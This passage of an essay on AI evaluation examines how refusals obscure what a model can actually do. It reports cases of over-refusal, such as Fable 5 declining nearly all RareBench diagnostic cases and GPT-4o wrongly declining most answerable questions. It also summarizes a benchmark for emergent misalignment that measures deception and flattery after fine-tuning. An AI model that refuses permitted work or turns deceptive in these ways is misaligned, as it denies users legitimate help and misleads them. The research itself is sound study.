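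Answered-only accuracy, at roughly 94 percent, would have been about right here even though the refusals were concentrated in biology and chemistry, probably because Fable 5 can answer almost every question on the test. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Anthropic considers the test saturated, meaning that top models have little room left to improve. When ability *a* is close to 1 everywhere, it can't vary much with willingness *w*. Refusals could distort the answered-only score far more on a test like SRE Bench, where Fable 5.1 fails many tasks even with help.

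### Finding the ability behind a refusal

This use of the Mythos 5 score assumes that the two products differ only in their safeguards and that Mythos 5 refused none of the questions. Anthropic describes the safeguards on the later Mythos 5.1 as more permissive, not absent, so refusals may lower a Mythos score too. Outsiders also can't easily check such scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that independent tests of Mythos 5 were impossible because it had no public release.

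If a model's refusals come from its training, there may be no version that is identical except for the refusals. The model from before the value change isn't a substitute, because the training may have changed its abilities as well as its willingness to answer. A copy with its refusals removed isn't one either, since Fafuła found that such copies of two models made more optimistic predictions than the originals.

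Evaluators can also retrain a model briefly to see whether a missing skill comes back. A National Research Council Canada study with a different purpose illustrates this. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion weights on 2,201 multiple-choice science questions from ARC. Its score on other ARC questions rose from 19.3 to 68.6 percent.

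Most of these questions have four options, so guessing would earn about 25 percent, and ignorance alone doesn't usually put a model below that. More likely, the model often wrote its answers in a form the marking program couldn't read, and the training fixed that. But when the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 8,500 harder science questions with worked solutions, its score rose from 48.1 to 74.1 percent, and some of that gain could easily be new learning.

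Retraining measures existing ability only if it brings out a skill without teaching it. Evaluators can make it more plausible that the skill was already there by using few examples, testing on topics the examples don't cover, and giving the original model the same training. Failing to recover the skill doesn't show that it is gone, since more training or a better method might have worked.

A third approach is to examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a question, rather than its answers. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the model will answer correctly. If the probe is also accurate on questions the model refuses, researchers could use it to estimate how many of them the model could have answered correctly.

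Refusals can inflate a probe's measure of a model's self-knowledge. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the probe's training labels grouped refusals with wrong answers. One Llama model refused 62.9 percent of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual recall, so a probe could have done well just by predicting refusals. When the researchers removed the refusals and retrained the probe, its advantage over predicting from the prompt's text fell from 24.9 to 20.8 on PopQA and from 21.3 to 17.7 on another quiz, TriviaQA, so about 17 percent of the apparent self-knowledge had come from refusals.

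The other 83 percent suggests that activations carry information about whether an answer will be right. But the researchers could check this only on questions the model attempted, so applying the probe to refused questions assumes that activations reflect knowledge in the same way when the model is about to refuse. Detecting that the model knows a fact also doesn't show that it could write a working program or finish a long analysis.

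People can read the failures instead. LatchBio did this when Fable 5.1's refusals made its scores hard to compare with those of Opus 5. One task was to determine whether cell profiles were more alike when they came from the same position on different laboratory plates. Both models detected that wells in the same position often held the same compound, which would exaggerate the effect, but only Fable 5.1 excluded those pairs. Its estimate was about a third of the naive one. This is evidence of better reasoning, but we can't tell from a few chosen examples how often it happens.

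Reading refusals for signs of ability also works only when they contain text. Of the 305 refusals that Okonkwo and colleagues recorded on MedXpertQA, 266 contained none. The other 39 contained substantial medical reasoning before the response was blocked, and a doctor could judge whether that reasoning was leading to the right answer.

Okonkwo and colleagues also used RareBench, in which a model reads a patient's symptoms and lists ten possible rare diseases. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. When the researchers presented the refused cases again with a plainer prompt, Fable 5 answered 104 of them. Its first-choice diagnosis was right in 39.4 percent of those, compared with 20.9 to 27.7 percent for the other models on the whole test. The researchers warn that the 104 cases are a self-selected subset.

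The paper's refusal rates by source show how uneven the selection was. About 42 of the 104 answers came from a set of 82 cases, and the cases Fable 5 answered in that set were almost all adult autoimmune diseases. Only 2 came from a set of 624, where the refused cases were mostly severe inherited disorders of childhood. The paper attributes these rates to the original prompt, but the numbers add up only for the plainer one. Even with both runs combined, Fable 5's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 4 to 94 percent.

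Researchers can also train a model to decline harmless questions with checkable answers. If they measure how well it answers them before this training, they can see how much of that ability a method recovers afterward.

### When lost ability looks like changed values

The main finding of Vishnubhotla and colleagues is about the opposite mistake. They fine-tuned four small models on ordinary tasks, without intending to change any values. Some of the tasks called for a very short answer, such as a single letter for ARC. The researchers then gave each model 1,840 unsafe requests and had Llama Guard, a program from Meta, judge the responses.

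Some of the models had become so used to short answers that they replied to the unsafe requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard called many of these replies unsafe, although a lone "C" is no help to anyone planning a crime. These are the ratings for the most accurate version of each model:

| Share of responses rated unsafe | Qwen, 4 billion weights | Qwen, 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
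| Before fine-tuning | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| After ARC, single-letter answers | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| After GSM8K, worked solutions | 8.5 | 7.0 |

Training on school science questions needn't have changed either model's values, although the first two rows alone suggest that it made both models dangerous. Vishnubhotla and colleagues say that Llama Guard misclassified a lack of capability as a lack of safety. The models may not lack the capability, though, because a model trained to give single letters may still be able to write a paragraph if the prompt explicitly requires one.

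They recommend always reporting the coherence of responses, which they measured by perplexity, or how improbable the text is under another language model. This measure would have flagged the single letters, but it wouldn't settle every disagreement between judges. For a smaller Llama model trained to follow general instructions, one judge counted fewer harmful responses as training went on, while another counted more fulfilled requests.

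Random variation in training can also affect how willing a model is to answer. In an earlier study, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, the same group (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned several copies of the same models on the same data with different random seeds. In the most extreme case, one copy fulfilled 73 percent of unsafe requests and another 82 percent. A before-and-after comparison can therefore leave uncertainty about how much a model's values changed, as well as how much capability it lost as a result.

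A benchmark published in November 2026 tries to keep these things apart. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, study emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated prompts. Their benchmark, EMERGE, measures eight kinds of bad behaviour before and after fine-tuning, including deception, discrimination and flattery of the user. It reports three other changes separately:

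- Capability, as the average change on ARC-Challenge, GSM8K and IFEval.
- Coherence, as the change in the share of responses that make sense, according to two language models acting as judges.
- Refusals, as the change in the share of prompts that the model declines.

EMERGE flags a result when bad behaviour increases and the average capability score falls by more than 5 points, because some of the apparent misbehaviour might be incompetence. How refusals are counted also depends on the behaviour. Refusing to help with something dangerous stays in the total as a good response, but the judges leave out refusals to answer factual questions because there is nothing to check for accuracy.

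Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets each. The table gives averages for five of the models. A misalignment shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the worst possible behaviour.

| Model | Misalignment shift | Capability, points | Coherence, points | Refusals, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 | −4.1 |
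| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 | +3.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 | +0.9 |

Ministral-3-14B and Gemma-3-4B each lost more than 5 points of capability. Ministral also showed the most misaligned behaviour, so part of its misalignment score may reflect lost ability. But lost ability can't explain the whole pattern, because Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much capability with less than half of Ministral's shift in behaviour, and Llama-3.3-70B lost little capability with a larger shift than Gemma's.

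Qwen3-8B's average score on ARC-Challenge, GSM8K and IFEval rose by a point, while the share of its responses that made sense fell by more than 25 percentage points. A developer who ran only those three benchmarks would have reported no loss of capability.

The 5-point flag can miss serious damage because it is based on an average. A model that lost 14 points on IFEval and nothing on the other two benchmarks would have an average loss of 4.7 points and would not be flagged, though Domingues and colleagues also publish the three changes separately. They trained each model only once per dataset, so they can't say how much the results depend on the random seed. They also exclude incoherent responses before measuring misbehaviour, so the misalignment scores have the same weakness as answered-only accuracy. If fine-tuning mostly garbles the responses to certain prompts, the remaining responses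 may not be typical.

### Whether the distinction holds on long tasks

When a model refuses a short question, it makes sense to ask whether it would have known the answer. Willingness and ability are harder to separate on long tasks, because persistence and care are part of the skill. Suppose a job takes 50 steps, and a model has a 99.5 percent chance of carrying out each one properly. It will finish about 78 percent of such jobs. If a value change makes it slightly quicker to give up or skip a check, so that the chance falls to 98 percent, it will finish only about 36 percent. The results would look the same whether we described the model as less willing to keep going or as worse at the job.

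In LatchBio's test, most of Fable 5.1's refusals outside biosecurity came after it had started work. In the median case it had written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands, and in 40 percent of cases it had opened a data file of a type common in cell biology. What the model finds while working may therefore trigger the refusal. A more able model might reach the sensitive data sooner and so refuse more often, which would make *w* depend on *a*.

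Knowing when to decline can also be a skill. *RefusalBench* (2025) tests whether models notice faults in the documents they have to answer from, and divides this into detecting a problem and identifying what kind it is. GPT-4o failed to decline in only 4.3 percent of the cases where it should have, but it wrongly declined more than 60 percent of the questions it could have answered. Counting only missed refusals would make its judgement look much better than it was.

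*HopRefusalBench* (2026) does something similar for models that search for evidence over several steps, and includes questions that have no valid answer. It treats finding the evidence, committing to a refusal and stopping efficiently as separate capabilities. When models searched, they abandoned between 20.4 and 67.3 percent of the refusals they had got right without searching, depending on the model, and corrected at most 16.9 percent of their failures. When they did refuse after searching, they gave the right reason in 84.7 to 98.4 percent of cases, so the main difficulty was committing to the refusal.

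These results are evidence against treating every refusal as unwillingness to answer, but some distinctions are still possible. *HopRefusalBench* measures several parts of a long task separately. An evaluator can also distinguish refusals of answerable questions from refusals of unanswerable ones by checking whether each question has an answer.

For the harder case of persistence, evaluators can define the capability cost for a stated use and a stated level of effort:

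cost = success rate of the original − success rate of the changed model, with the same task, prompt, tools and number of attempts

With invented numbers, the cost of one value change might look like this:

| Effort | Original | Changed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, plain prompt | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| One attempt, prompt asks the model to finish and check its work | 72 | 66 | 6 |
| Five attempts with that prompt, success if any passes a check | 85 | 84 | 1 |

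A company that gives the model one plain instruction loses 20 points, while one that can check the results and try again loses 1. The 19-point difference between the rows is the part of the loss that a user can recover, though five attempts cost up to five times as much as one. Companies can use these figures without deciding whether persistence is a form of willingness or of ability.

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar distinction for persuasion tests, which have no common rule for handling refusals. Scoring refusals as zero measures how the model performs as deployed, while excluding them measures how it performs when it is willing to answer. When evaluating a value change, the difference between the two scores may matter more than either score.

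Part of the objection still holds, because this reply provides no single measure of ability that is independent of effort. The best result an evaluator obtains is also only a lower limit on what the model can do, since a better prompt or more attempts might raise it. And the conditions have to include details that evaluators often leave out, such as the harness. Fable 5.1 refused more often in Pi than in Claude Code on every benchmark LatchBio tested, with the largest gap, a threefold one, on SpatialBench-Verified. A capability loss measured in one harness may therefore not apply to someone who uses the other.
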